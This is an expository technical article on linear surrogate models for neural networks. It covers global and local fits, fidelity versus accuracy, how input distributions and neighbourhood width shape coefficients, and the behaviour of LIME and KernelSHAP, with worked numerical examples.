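# Linear surrogate models for explaining and regularising neural networks

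## What a linear surrogate is and what it can be asked

A linear surrogate is a linear model that an analyst fits to the predictions of a more complicated model, usually a neural network, to read its coefficients as an account of how the network behaves. The network still makes the predictions, and the surrogate helps explain them. A linear model is easier to interpret because it has one coefficient per input, whereas a network has dozens to billions of parameters that mean very little individually. A linear model can also be used during training, when the training procedure pulls the network towards it.

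### Networks, linear models and least squares

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x1, x2 and so on, called features (such as an applicant's income or a patient's age), and returns a number, the prediction. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions come close to the known outcomes, or labels, in a set of examples. The nonlinear functions allow the slope of f to differ from place to place. For example, two units are enough to build |x|, which has slope −1 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right.

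A linear model has the form g(x) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …, where the coefficient β1 is the change in output when x1 increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed. This change is the same whatever the features' starting values.

Now suppose a network computes f = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2. Raising x1 by one unit changes the output by 1 + x2, which is an increase of 1 if x2 is 0 and of 4 if x2 is 3. If x2 is −1, the output doesn't change, and if x2 is below −1, the output falls. The effect of x2 depends on x1 in the same way. No single pair of coefficients describes this function everywhere, because it contains the product x1x2. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other.

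One can still look for the closest linear model, usually by least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. For example, f equals 1, 2, 2 and 4 at the four inputs where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. Least squares gives g = 0.75 + 1.5x1 + 1.5x2, which is off by 0.25 at every point. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in f that the model reproduces. It equals one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of f from its average. A perfect fit scores 1, and a model no better than always predicting the average scores 0. Here R² is 1 − 0.25/4.75, or about 0.95, but the fitted slope of 1.5 in x1 is wrong at all four points, where the true slope is either 1 or 2. The coefficients also depend on the inputs chosen. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 2 instead, both coefficients become 2.

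Logistic regression is the standard linear tool for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults. It computes a linear score z = β0 + β1x1 + … and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each extra unit of a feature multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor, which is about 2 for a coefficient of 0.7. A coefficient is still not a fixed change in probability, because doubling the odds raises a probability of 1% to about 2% but a probability of 50% to 67%.

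### The network, its surrogate and the label-trained linear model

An analyst can fit a linear model to two different things, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the two fits as the same minimisation problem with one substitution. With squared error they are:

- label-trained linear model: choose g to minimise the average of (g(x) − y)², where y is the true label;
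- linear surrogate: choose g to minimise the average of (g(x) − f(x))², where f(x) is the network's prediction.

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs, and accuracy is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the labels. A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs the network receives, while a local surrogate covers only the region around one input.

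Fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted all three models to a dataset of medical insurance costs. Against the true costs, the network reached an R² of 0.87, the label-trained linear model 0.78, and the surrogate only 0.67, even though the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's output. Eshbaugh calls this share the linearity score, λ(f).

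Part of this result holds by definition. Least squares on the labels finds the linear model closest to the labels, so no other linear model, including the surrogate, can do better on the data used for the fit. The surrogate does worse than that model only if the network's errors have a linear trend in the features. The size of the gap is more surprising. If all three scores came from exact fits on the same data, that trend would account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of only 0.13 that the network missed in total. A linear correction would then raise the network's score to about 0.98, which is hard to believe of a network trained on those same features. Differences between the fitting data and the scoring data probably explain some of the gap. The distinction still holds, because 0.92 and 0.67 measure agreement with different things.

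Surrogates are older than these linear versions, and an early kind reversed the accuracy ranking by beating similar models trained directly on the labels. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a decision tree (a flowchart of tests on the features) to imitate its answers. On a heart-disease dataset, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the extracted tree 81.8%, while two standard algorithms that grew trees from the labels managed 71.0% and 74.6%. The extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases. It beat the label-trained trees on all four datasets, though on one the margin was not statistically significant. This is probably because a tree runs short of examples near its lower branches, and a network can label as many invented cases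 as the algorithm needs. A linear model with a handful of coefficients has no such shortage, so it has much less to gain from imitating a network.

Linear surrogates became widely known through LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and states that a good local fit does not imply a good global one, since a feature can matter near one input and hardly at all elsewhere.

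Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target network's errors and spurious relationships, so fidelity and real-world accuracy need separate checks.

### Three questions about one coefficient

Suppose that a surrogate for a lender's network assigns some coefficient to "holds a credit card". A reader might take that number as a statement about what the network computes, about what goes along with default in the lender's records, or about what would happen to a borrower who was given a card. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these readings by defining what it would mean for the feature to be irrelevant under each:

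- Functional: the output of f never changes when the feature changes and the others stay fixed.
- Statistical: the feature carries no information about the outcome, either by itself or once the other features are known (these are two different conditions).
- Causal: setting the feature by intervention leaves the distribution of the outcome as it was.

All three answers differ in the following invented example. Half of a lender's borrowers have a steady income. Credit cards are held by 80% of those with a steady income and 20% of the rest. A borrower's chance of default starts at 20%, falls by 15 percentage points if they have a steady income, and rises by 2 points if they hold a card, because a card makes it easier to run up debt. The lender trains its network on income alone.

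| Question about the card | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the network's prediction change if only the card entry changes? | Not at all |
| How does the default rate of cardholders compare with that of other borrowers? | 7 points lower (10% against 17%) |
| How would the default rate change if everyone had a card, compared with nobody? | 2 points higher |

Cardholders default less often because most of them have steady incomes, although the card itself slightly raises the risk of default. A surrogate on both income and card gives the card a coefficient of zero, which correctly describes the network. A surrogate on the card column alone gives it about −8 points, because the card stands in for income. The label-trained linear model on both columns gives +2 points, which happens to be the causal effect, but only because income is the only confounder in this made-up example. If the records did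 not contain income, the same procedure would return −7. It is impossible to tell from the coefficient alone which of these situations produced it.

In the mid-1990s researchers trained several models, including a neural network, to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-learning program produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk. Caruana (2017) explained that this pattern was real, because doctors considered these patients very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care, and because the patients tended to seek help sooner. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and a hospital that used it to decide on admissions could have harmed people with asthma. The team instead chose logistic regression for use on patients. A linear surrogate with a negative coefficient for asthma could have described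 both the network and the records correctly, but it would have been a mistake to withhold intensive treatment because patients who received it had a low risk.

Different users need different explanations. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features. One version breaks the correlations between features and gives credit only to those the model uses, while the other respects the correlations and spreads credit over related features. For a logistic regression that predicted loan default, they ranked each applicant's features by each version and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The ranking that ignored correlations lowered the predicted odds of default much faster, as expected when the aim is to change this particular model's output.

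Their second test aimed instead to recover the genes behind a drug response. They simulated the response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and tried to identify the 40 from a sparse linear model. This time the version that spreads credit did better, because the sparse model had picked some genes from correlated groups and dropped others that mattered. That version succeeded in learning about the data, but it identified the true causes only because the simulation contained no hidden common cause of genes and response.

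The answers do agree under some conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that if an experimenter assigns a feature at random and the trial covers every value of interest, the feature is unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it. If the outcome is an exact and suitably smooth function f of the features and no feature is redundant, the functional reading and the statistical one (with the other features known) also agree about which features are irrelevant. Records of loans or hospital stays seldom meet either set of conditions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods measure associations, and that a causal reading needs rarely stated assumptions about how the data arose.

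Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, show that a feature's importance to a predictive model can overstate or understate its causal effect. They define the causal effect as the difference in the average outcome between setting the feature to +1 and setting it to −1, on a standardised scale, and compare it with a common importance score. A feature caused by the outcome scores high but has no effect on it. For example, debt-collection letters predict default extremely well, but stopping them would cure nobody's default. A feature that acts on the outcome only through another feature the model also receives scores low, even though changing it would have a large effect. So we cannot conclude from a coefficient near zero that a feature is harmless to change, or from a large one that changing it would help.

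### Explaining a finished network and constraining one in training

So far, the surrogate has been fitted to a network f that is already trained, and it leaves f unchanged. If f is strongly curved, the surrogate fits badly, and little helps except looking at smaller regions. One response is to use a simpler model instead of the network. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, prefer models that are simple enough to read directly, wherever such models suffice, and reserve after-the-fact explanation for the many cases in which a complex model predicts better.

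There is also a middle course, which is to keep the network and change what its training rewards. Ordinary training looks for weights that make a loss small, for example the average squared error on the labels. A penalty adds a second term:

total loss = average of (f(x) − y)² + α · P(f)

P(f) is a number that grows as the network departs from some desired behaviour, and the penalty weight α sets how much P(f) counts relative to predictive error. When α is zero, training proceeds as usual. As α grows, training favours a smaller P, even if errors on the labels increase. For example, P(f) could be the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of a linear model fitted beforehand. A very large α would then produce a network that mostly copies the linear model.

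Such a penalty changes f itself, so it can make a surrogate's coefficients describe what the network computes more accurately. It does not make the other two readings more reliable. A pneumonia network pulled towards a linear model of the same hospital records would still assign a lower risk to patients with asthma, and the asthma coefficient would still be no guide to how doctors should treat them.

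## Fitting one linear model to a whole network

A global surrogate uses one set of coefficients to approximate a whole network. Fitting it takes a few lines of code. Choosing the inputs and the output scale beforehand matters more, because either choice can change the coefficients while the network stays the same.

### The procedure

An analyst who has a trained network f proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs and run the network on them.
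2. Choose the scale of the output, for example a probability or its log-odds.
3. Find the linear model g that minimises the average of (g(x) − f(x))².
4. Compare g with f on fresh inputs from the same source.

The inputs can come from the data the network is used on or from a distribution the analyst chooses. They need no labels, so the analyst can use as many as they like. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived the exact least-squares fit from the network's weights, without sampling any inputs, by assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. Their formulas cover networks with a single hidden layer.

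Least squares has an explicit solution for the slopes:

β = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f)

Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the features, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Cov(x, f) lists the covariance of each feature with the network's output. If the features are uncorrelated, each slope is Cov(xj, f)/Var(xj). The intercept makes the average of g equal the average of f. Slopes depend on the units of the features, so analysts usually standardise the features before comparing slopes.

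Step 4 needs fresh inputs because a linear model with 50 features can usually reproduce any 51 predictions exactly, whatever the network computes. The linearity score, as Eshbaugh (2025) defines it in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, a version of the study that introduced it, is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where E is the average over the chosen inputs and g is the best linear model for them. A constant is also a linear model, with every slope at zero, so the true λ cannot be negative. An estimate from fresh inputs can still come out slightly below zero.

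A high score means that the two models give similar outputs, not that they use the same features. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of approximating random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They concluded that similar predictions are not enough to explain the original model. A surrogate can make similar predictions using different variables. Likewise, when a linear model approximates a network and two features nearly duplicate each other, it can put its weight on either and score about equally well.

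### Class decisions, probabilities and log-odds

When a network predicts a price, the output scale is usually obvious. When it predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the linear model can be fitted to the final decision, the probability p, or the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which most such networks compute just before converting them to a probability.

Decisions are usually the worst choice because they discard so much information. A lender's network might give one borrower a 51% chance of default and another 99%, but make the same decision for both.

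The choice between probability and log-odds is less clear. Suppose a network's log-odds equal 3x exactly, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. On the log-odds scale, the surrogate has a slope of 3 and λ is 1. On the probability scale, the best slope is about 0.34 and λ is about 0.88, because the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. A reported λ is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale is stated.

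This seems to favour log-odds, but on that scale moving from a probability of 99.99% to 99.999% adds 2.3, slightly more than moving from 50% to 90%. If a network makes many extreme predictions, much of the squared error that the fit minimises will come from differences that hardly anyone cares about.

A compromise is to use a logistic regression as the surrogate and fit it by minimising the average of −f ln g − (1 − f) ln(1 − g), where f is the network's probability and g is the surrogate's. Burger used this method for surrogates around individual points, and it works equally well for a whole network. The loss is smallest when the probabilities agree, and differences between 99.99% and 99.999% add almost nothing to it. This is not a least-squares fit, so the formulas below do not apply to it exactly.

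### What a slope means when the network is curved

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the coefficients of a linear model fitted to f by least squares depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if f is nonlinear. In their simplest example, f is x². The fitted line has a slope of zero when the inputs are spread evenly around zero, and a positive slope when all the inputs are positive.

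This dependence can make an effect appear where none exists. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) imagine a study in which the same curve relates income to education for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted to each group have different slopes, so an analyst might conclude that education affects income differently for men and women. Separate surrogates for two groups of borrowers could mislead in the same way, even if group membership is not an input to the network.

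Buja and colleagues show that, with a single feature, the linear model's slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of points. Each pair's weight is proportional to the squared distance between its two x values, so pairs that lie far apart dominate the average.

It is also a weighted average of the derivative of f. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, builds on a 1996 theorem by Yitzhaki that gives the weight at each point t:

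w(t) = E[x − E(x) | x > t] · P(x > t) / Var(x)

The weights on the derivatives add up to 1, peak at the mean of x and drop to zero at the ends of its range. For inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the weights are 6t(1 − t), so the derivative at the midpoint gets a weight of 1.5 and the derivatives at 0 and 1 get none. The slope therefore barely reflects unusual behaviour of the network near the ends of the range.

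With several features, Kunievsky proves that a feature's slope is a weighted average of derivatives if the feature's expected value is also a linear function of the other features. Independent features and jointly Gaussian features both satisfy this condition. If it fails, the slope shrinks and becomes biased.

In one of Kunievsky's simulations, the outcome is sin²(x2) + x2², which does not depend on x1, but x1 tends to follow sin(x2). The linear model gives x1 a slope of −0.51 because a straight line in x2 cannot reproduce the curved outcome, and x1 helps predict the part that the line misses. The theorem applies to any outcome, including a network's predictions, so a global surrogate can give a sizeable coefficient to a feature that the network does not use. In the lender example, the credit card correctly got a coefficient of zero, but only because steady income was a yes-or-no feature.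 Any function of one yes-or-no feature is linear, so the surrogate left no error that the card could help predict.

Curvature also makes the slopes vary from one sample of inputs to the next. In ordinary regression, much of this variation comes from noise in the labels. A network's output usually has no noise, since the same input always gives the same prediction, but Buja and colleagues show that a curved function and random inputs produce sampling variation even without it. The usual standard error formula miscalculates this variation, so they recommend resampling whole cases and refitting, or using an equivalent correction known as the sandwich estimator. In their data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the correction raised the standard error for the share of industrial property from 0.32 to 0.59, which made a seemingly clear effect doubtful. With a surrogate, the analyst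 can generally reduce the variation by running the network on more inputs.

### Gaussian inputs and the average gradient

For independent Gaussian inputs the weights take a particularly simple form, and the slopes equal the average gradient of the network. (The gradient is the list of derivatives of f, one for each feature.)

To see why, take one standard normal feature with density φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). Differentiating gives φ′(x) = −xφ(x). The variance of x is 1, so the least-squares slope is just the covariance of x and f, and integration by parts does the rest:

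Cov(x, f) = ∫ x f(x) φ(x) dx = −∫ f(x) φ′(x) dx = ∫ f′(x) φ(x) dx = E[f′(x)]

The boundary term vanishes because φ shrinks much faster than any ordinary network grows, and the argument still holds if f has isolated kinks. If the feature has variance σ², the covariance becomes σ²E[f′(x)], and dividing by the variance gives the same slope, E[f′(x)]. With several independent features, we apply the argument to each one while holding the others fixed, then average over the others.

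The integration step is Stein's lemma. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives the general version, Cov(x, f) = Cov(x) · E[∇f], which also covers correlated Gaussian features. Multiplying both sides by Cov(x)⁻¹ still gives the average gradient, E[∇f].

For example, the function f = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 has gradient (1 + x2, 1 + x1). If the inputs are independent standard normals, both have mean zero, so the gradient averages to (1, 1) and the surrogate is g = 1 + x1 + x2, which omits only the product x1x2. The three varying terms of f are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so f has variance 3. The surrogate g accounts for 2 of that 3, so λ = 2/3.

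If the mean of x1 moves to 2 and everything else stays the same, the average gradient becomes (1, 3) and the surrogate is g = 1 + x1 + 3x2. With x1 = 2 + z, where z is standard normal, f = 3 + z + 3x2 + zx2. Its variance is now 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, of which the surrogate reproduces 10, so λ = 0.909.

| Mean of x1 | Slopes | Variance of f | Variance the surrogate misses | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0.667 |
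| 2 | (1, 3) | 11 | 1 | 0.909 |

The network is the same in both rows. Moving x1 tripled the slope of x2 and left the slope of x1 unchanged, even though the distribution of x2 stayed the same. The score rose because the output now varies more, while the surrogate's typical error stayed at 1. It is therefore sensible to report the error in the units of the output next to λ. The old surrogate, 1 + x1 + x2, has a mean squared error of 5 on the new inputs and an R² of only 0.545 against the network, so keeping it after the shift would also be a mistake.

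For the same function, the usual formula also underestimates the standard errors of the slopes. With 300 standard normal inputs, it gives about 0.06 for each slope, but the standard deviation between samples is about 0.10. This happens because the surrogate's errors are largest where the features are far from zero, and those points influence the slope most.

Outside the Gaussian case, the slope and the average gradient can differ. For f = x³ with x uniform between −1 and 1, the average gradient is 1 and the least-squares slope is 0.6. Both are valid, since the slope gives the best linear predictions of f and the average gradient gives the average response to a small change. Software can compute a network's gradient directly, so an analyst who wants the average gradient does not need a surrogate. Arcadia Science (2025) computed gradients this way for networks trained on simulated genetic data,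 and their average over the test points accurately recovered the additive effects built into the simulation.

Belrose and Rigg tested whether coefficients from a Gaussian fit matter in a real network. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and fitted a surrogate with one set of slopes per digit. Then they removed from every test image the directions to which the surrogate responded most strongly. Removing four directions brought the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to guessing, although people could still read the images. This shows that the network's accuracy depends on the directions the surrogate found, but not that the network uses them linearly.

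Belrose and Rigg also measured the fit during training. The share of variance the linear surrogate missed (1 − λ) began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000. For a surrogate with squares and products of the features, this share hardly changed over the same period. The network seems to have learned mostly linear patterns first and pairwise interactions later, so a linear surrogate would describe an early version of this network better than a later, presumably more accurate one. The missed share fell in the first few hundred steps, but this dip disappeared when they used a different measure to compare predicted probabilities, so it may reflect the choice of scale more than the network.

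### When the surrogate and the label-trained model agree

The label-trained linear model has the same formula as the surrogate, with the labels y in place of f. Subtracting one from the other gives

β(surrogate) − β(label-trained) = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, f − y)

The two sets of slopes are equal if and only if the network's errors, f − y, are uncorrelated with every input. If a network's predictions are right except that each is shrunk 10% of the way towards the average, its surrogate's slopes are 10% too small.

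Training tends to remove any linear trend in the inputs from a network's errors, because subtracting the trend reduces the squared error and most networks are flexible enough to subtract it. Some trend can remain if training stops early, a penalty keeps the weights small, the loss is not squared error, or the new data come from a different population.

When a global surrogate is fitted to a well-trained network on inputs like its training data, its coefficients are nearly the same as those of an ordinary regression on the labels, so they reveal little about the network that isn't already in the data. The surrogate is more useful when there are no labels, or as a check on the network, because a clear difference between the two sets of coefficients reveals a linear error that better training could fix.

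The formula also shows how much accuracy the surrogate loses compared with a linear model trained on the labels. If both are exact least-squares fits on the same sample, the label-trained model's R² on the labels exceeds the surrogate's by the variance of the difference between their predictions, divided by the variance of y. The difference between their predictions is the linear trend in the network's errors, so the gap in R² cannot be larger than the share of variance that the network leaves unexplained.

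### Eshbaugh's four datasets

Eshbaugh compared the three models on an artificial dataset and three real ones, using networks with two or three hidden layers. The first three columns of numbers are R² against the labels. The last is the label-trained score divided by the network's score, which Eshbaugh does not calculate.

| Dataset | Label-trained | Network | Surrogate | λ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
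| Artificial, x · sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| California house values | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The artificial dataset follows the curve x · sin(x), with added noise, for x from −4 to 4. The network learned the curve about as well as the noise allows, but both linear models failed completely. The function is symmetric about zero, so the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other and the global slope is zero. The only feature therefore gets a coefficient of roughly zero, even though it determines everything the network predicts. Eshbaugh attributes the failure to a lack of locally linear regions, but x · sin(x) is smooth and nearly straight over short stretches. Between 0 and 2, a line explains about 99% of its variance.

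The insurance result needs a correction. The text of Eshbaugh's paper reports an R² of 0.6659 for the surrogate on the true costs, which is the 0.67 that made the surrogate look far worse than the label-trained model. If that figure were right, the formula above would imply that a linear trend accounts for nearly nine tenths of the variance the network leaves unexplained, which is implausible.

The figure is most likely a copying error. The paper's results table lists 0.7835 for the surrogate and 0.7836 for the label-trained model, and the average over five runs is 0.7832, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. The same table lists 0.6659 as the linearity score for concrete. A mismatch between fitting and scoring data, a penalty that shrank the surrogate's slopes, or a mistake in converting predictions back to dollars could also explain the figure.

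With the table's figure, the insurance surrogate and the label-trained model are practically tied, as the derivation predicts for a well-trained network. The surrogate trails the label-trained model by 0.012 on concrete and 0.010 on California house values, so a linear trend would account for a plausible 9% and 5% of the network's unexplained variance. Eshbaugh emphasises that some high-fidelity surrogates do worse than the label-trained model, but the margins here are small.

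The gap between surrogate and network is larger, for example 0.78 against 0.87 on the insurance data. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's predictive advantage comes from the nonlinear remainder. This is right but almost guaranteed, since no linear model can beat the label-trained one on the sample it was fitted to, so any improvement there has to be nonlinear.

The ratio column suggests that λ adds little information beyond the two R² values. If the network's errors are uncorrelated with the inputs and with its own predictions, the surrogate equals the label-trained model, and λ is exactly the label-trained R² divided by the network's R². This ratio is within about 0.03 of the measured λ on all four datasets. For a well-trained network, then, one can estimate how linear it is from the two R² values without fitting a surrogate.

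A λ of 0.67 for concrete means that the linear model does not explain about a third of the variation in the network's predictions. One remedy is to add squares and products of the features. In Belrose and Rigg's digit experiment, a surrogate of this kind still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training. However, it needs many more coefficients, because 100 features have 4,950 pairwise products. Another remedy is to divide the input space and fit a separate linear model in each part. A method of this type, called SLIM, performed best overall on regression tasks in a comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues. They still preferred a single linear model for linear effects where it performed comparably, because it is easier to read.

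## Fitting a linear model around a single prediction

If a network is too nonlinear for one linear model to describe, an analyst can instead fit a local surrogate around a single input. The surrogate might explain why a lender's network gave one applicant a 30% chance of default, without covering every other applicant. Its coefficients depend heavily on which inputs count as near, and there is still no principled rule for choosing those inputs.

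### How LIME works on tabular data

LIME is the best-known method of this kind. Its inventors designed it for text and images, but the software also handles tables of numbers. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) sets out the steps for a table. The input to explain is x*, which has d features.

1. Divide each feature's range into bins that hold equal numbers of training examples. The default is four bins, so an applicant's income might fall in a bin from £28,000 to £41,000.
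2. Create n random inputs. For each feature, pick a bin at random, then draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin.
3. Run the network on each random input xi to get f(xi).
4. Replace each random input with d simplified features, zi. A simplified feature is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as in x*, and 0 otherwise.
5. Give each random input a weight πi = exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is its distance from x* and ν is the width of the neighbourhood.
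6. Fit a linear model g to the predictions, using the simplified features.

The last step minimises

(1/n) Σ πi (f(xi) − g(zi))² + λ Σ βj²

The first term is weighted least squares, so errors near x* count more than errors far away. The second is a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients slightly.

Because the features are binned, a coefficient of 0.05 for income means, roughly, that the predicted risk is 5 points higher when income falls in the applicant's own bin than in another, so the coefficient is not a slope. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with the default software and many samples, the explanation depends only on which bins contain x*. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation even if the network treats them very differently, and a small pay rise that moves someone into the next bin can change the explanation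 completely.

The default neighbourhood is also wide. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) give the default width as 0.75√d and argue that it is too large to be truly local. The weights support this. By default, D² is the number of features that fall in a different bin from x*. A random input that matches x* in every bin gets a weight of 1, and one that matches in none still gets exp(−d/(1.125d)), or about 0.41, however many features there are. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as 0.75d, which would make the weights even more equal.

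### How KernelSHAP changes the weights

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, solves a very similar regression without the bins. It creates samples by keeping some of the input's features and switching the rest to baseline values, such as averages. A sample that keeps s of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, so g must match f exactly at the baseline and at the input itself. With these weights, the coefficients are Shapley values, and they add up to the difference between the two predictions.

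LIME always gives more weight to samples closer to the input, but KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric in the number of features kept and removed. With ten features, a sample that keeps only one gets the same weight as a sample that keeps nine, and about 70 times the weight of a sample that keeps five.

For example, take f = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Each feature is either 0 or 1, so there are four possible samples. Fitting them with ordinary least squares gives g = 0.75 + 1.5x1 + 1.5x2, with an error of 0.25 at every point. KernelSHAP gives g = 1 + 1.5x1 + 1.5x2, which is exact at the baseline and the input but off by 0.5 at the other two points. The slopes happen to agree here. As Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out, KernelSHAP's weights are designed to produce Shapley values, not an accurate local approximation.

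### From a wide neighbourhood to the gradient

The effect of the neighbourhood's width is easiest to see when the features are not binned. Suppose the analyst draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on x*, with standard deviation σ for every feature, and fits g by ordinary least squares. As with a global surrogate on Gaussian inputs, the slopes of g equal the average gradient of f over the neighbourhood. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach the gradient of f at x*, provided f has no kink there.

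Take the running example, f = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2, at the point (−0.0951, −0.3330). The gradient is (1 + x2, 1 + x1), which is (0.667, 0.905) at this point. Writing each input as x* + σz, where z is standard normal, gives

f = f(x*) + 0.667σz1 + 0.905σz2 + σ²z1z2

The linear terms have a variance of 1.264σ² and the product has a variance of σ⁴, so R² = 1.264/(1.264 + σ²).

| Width σ | Slopes | R² |
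|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.667, 0.905) | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | (0.667, 0.905) | 0.83 |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.905) | 0.56 |

The slopes are the same at every width because the gradient changes linearly, so the changes on opposite sides of x* cancel. The surrogate describes the centre equally well in all three rows, but it describes the neighbourhood less well as the width grows.

For f = x³ at zero, the surrogate's slope depends on the neighbourhood's width σ, but its R² does not. The derivative, 3x², is 0 at zero and averages 3σ² over the neighbourhood, so the surrogate's slope is 0.03 when σ is 0.1 and 3 when σ is 1. R² is 0.6 at every width, because stretching the neighbourhood stretches the cubic and its best line in proportion. An analyst who compared only the R² values would have no reason to prefer one width to another, even though these two slopes differ by a factor of 100.

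Both slopes are valid. The gradient of 0 describes a tiny change in x, and the slope of 3 describes the overall trend between roughly −1 and 1. In the lender's case, a narrow neighbourhood would show an applicant the effect of earning an extra pound, and a wide one the effect of earning several thousand more. It makes sense to choose a width that suits the change the reader has in mind, and to report that width with the coefficients.

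### How a bad width can hide a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to when the network is linear, with slopes aj. They assumed normally distributed samples and no ridge penalty, and measured D as the ordinary distance between xi and x* instead of counting bins. With many samples, each coefficient approaches aj times a factor that depends on the width, the bin edges, the distribution of the samples and the position of x*. A feature that f ignores correctly gets a coefficient of zero.

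However, the constants differ between features. In one experiment f was 10x1 − 10x2, and eight other features had no effect. At a width of 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53 the second coefficient disappeared.

The theorem has a simple interpretation that explains why. The constant is the weighted average of xj inside the applicant's bin minus the weighted average outside it. If the two averages are equal, the coefficient is zero. Suppose a feature is standard normal, its slope is 10 and its value in x* is 0.5. With four bins, this value falls between 0 and 0.674, and the formula gives:

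| Width ν | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −1.1 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 3.2 |

At a width of 0.5, the coefficient has the opposite sign to the slope. The value 0.5 is closer to the upper edge of its bin than to the lower one, so most of the nearby inputs outside the bin lie above the bin. Outputs inside the bin are lower than the outputs for those inputs, which makes the coefficient negative. Someone who took its sign as the direction of the feature's effect would wrongly conclude that raising the feature reduces the prediction.

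The default software avoids this problem because its weights depend only on which bins match. If f is linear and there is no ridge penalty, the width does not affect the coefficient, which is 4.3 in this example. But Garreau and von Luxburg show that coefficients can still be zero at certain widths under the default weights. Without a penalty, this can happen only if f is nonlinear.

Binning also makes the surrogate inaccurate at the input it is meant to explain. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the gap between g and f at x* generally does not shrink to zero, even with a linear f and unlimited samples.

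### Why repeated runs disagree

LIME draws its inputs at random, so two runs on the same prediction give different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, in the linear case, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The neighbourhood's width also affects how much the slopes vary between runs. In the running example, if the analyst draws inputs directly from the Gaussian neighbourhood, each slope has a standard deviation of about σ√(3/n). With 300 samples, narrowing σ from 1 to 0.1 reduces this from 0.10 to 0.01, because f is nearly linear in a small neighbourhood.

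LIME loses this advantage because it draws inputs from the whole range and then gives most of them small weights. Suppose there are ten independent standard normal features, x* lies at their mean, and the weights depend on Euclidean distance. At a width of 1, 10,000 samples carry about as much information as 2,400 equally weighted ones. At a width of 0.5, they carry only about as much as 60. The loss gets much worse with more features.

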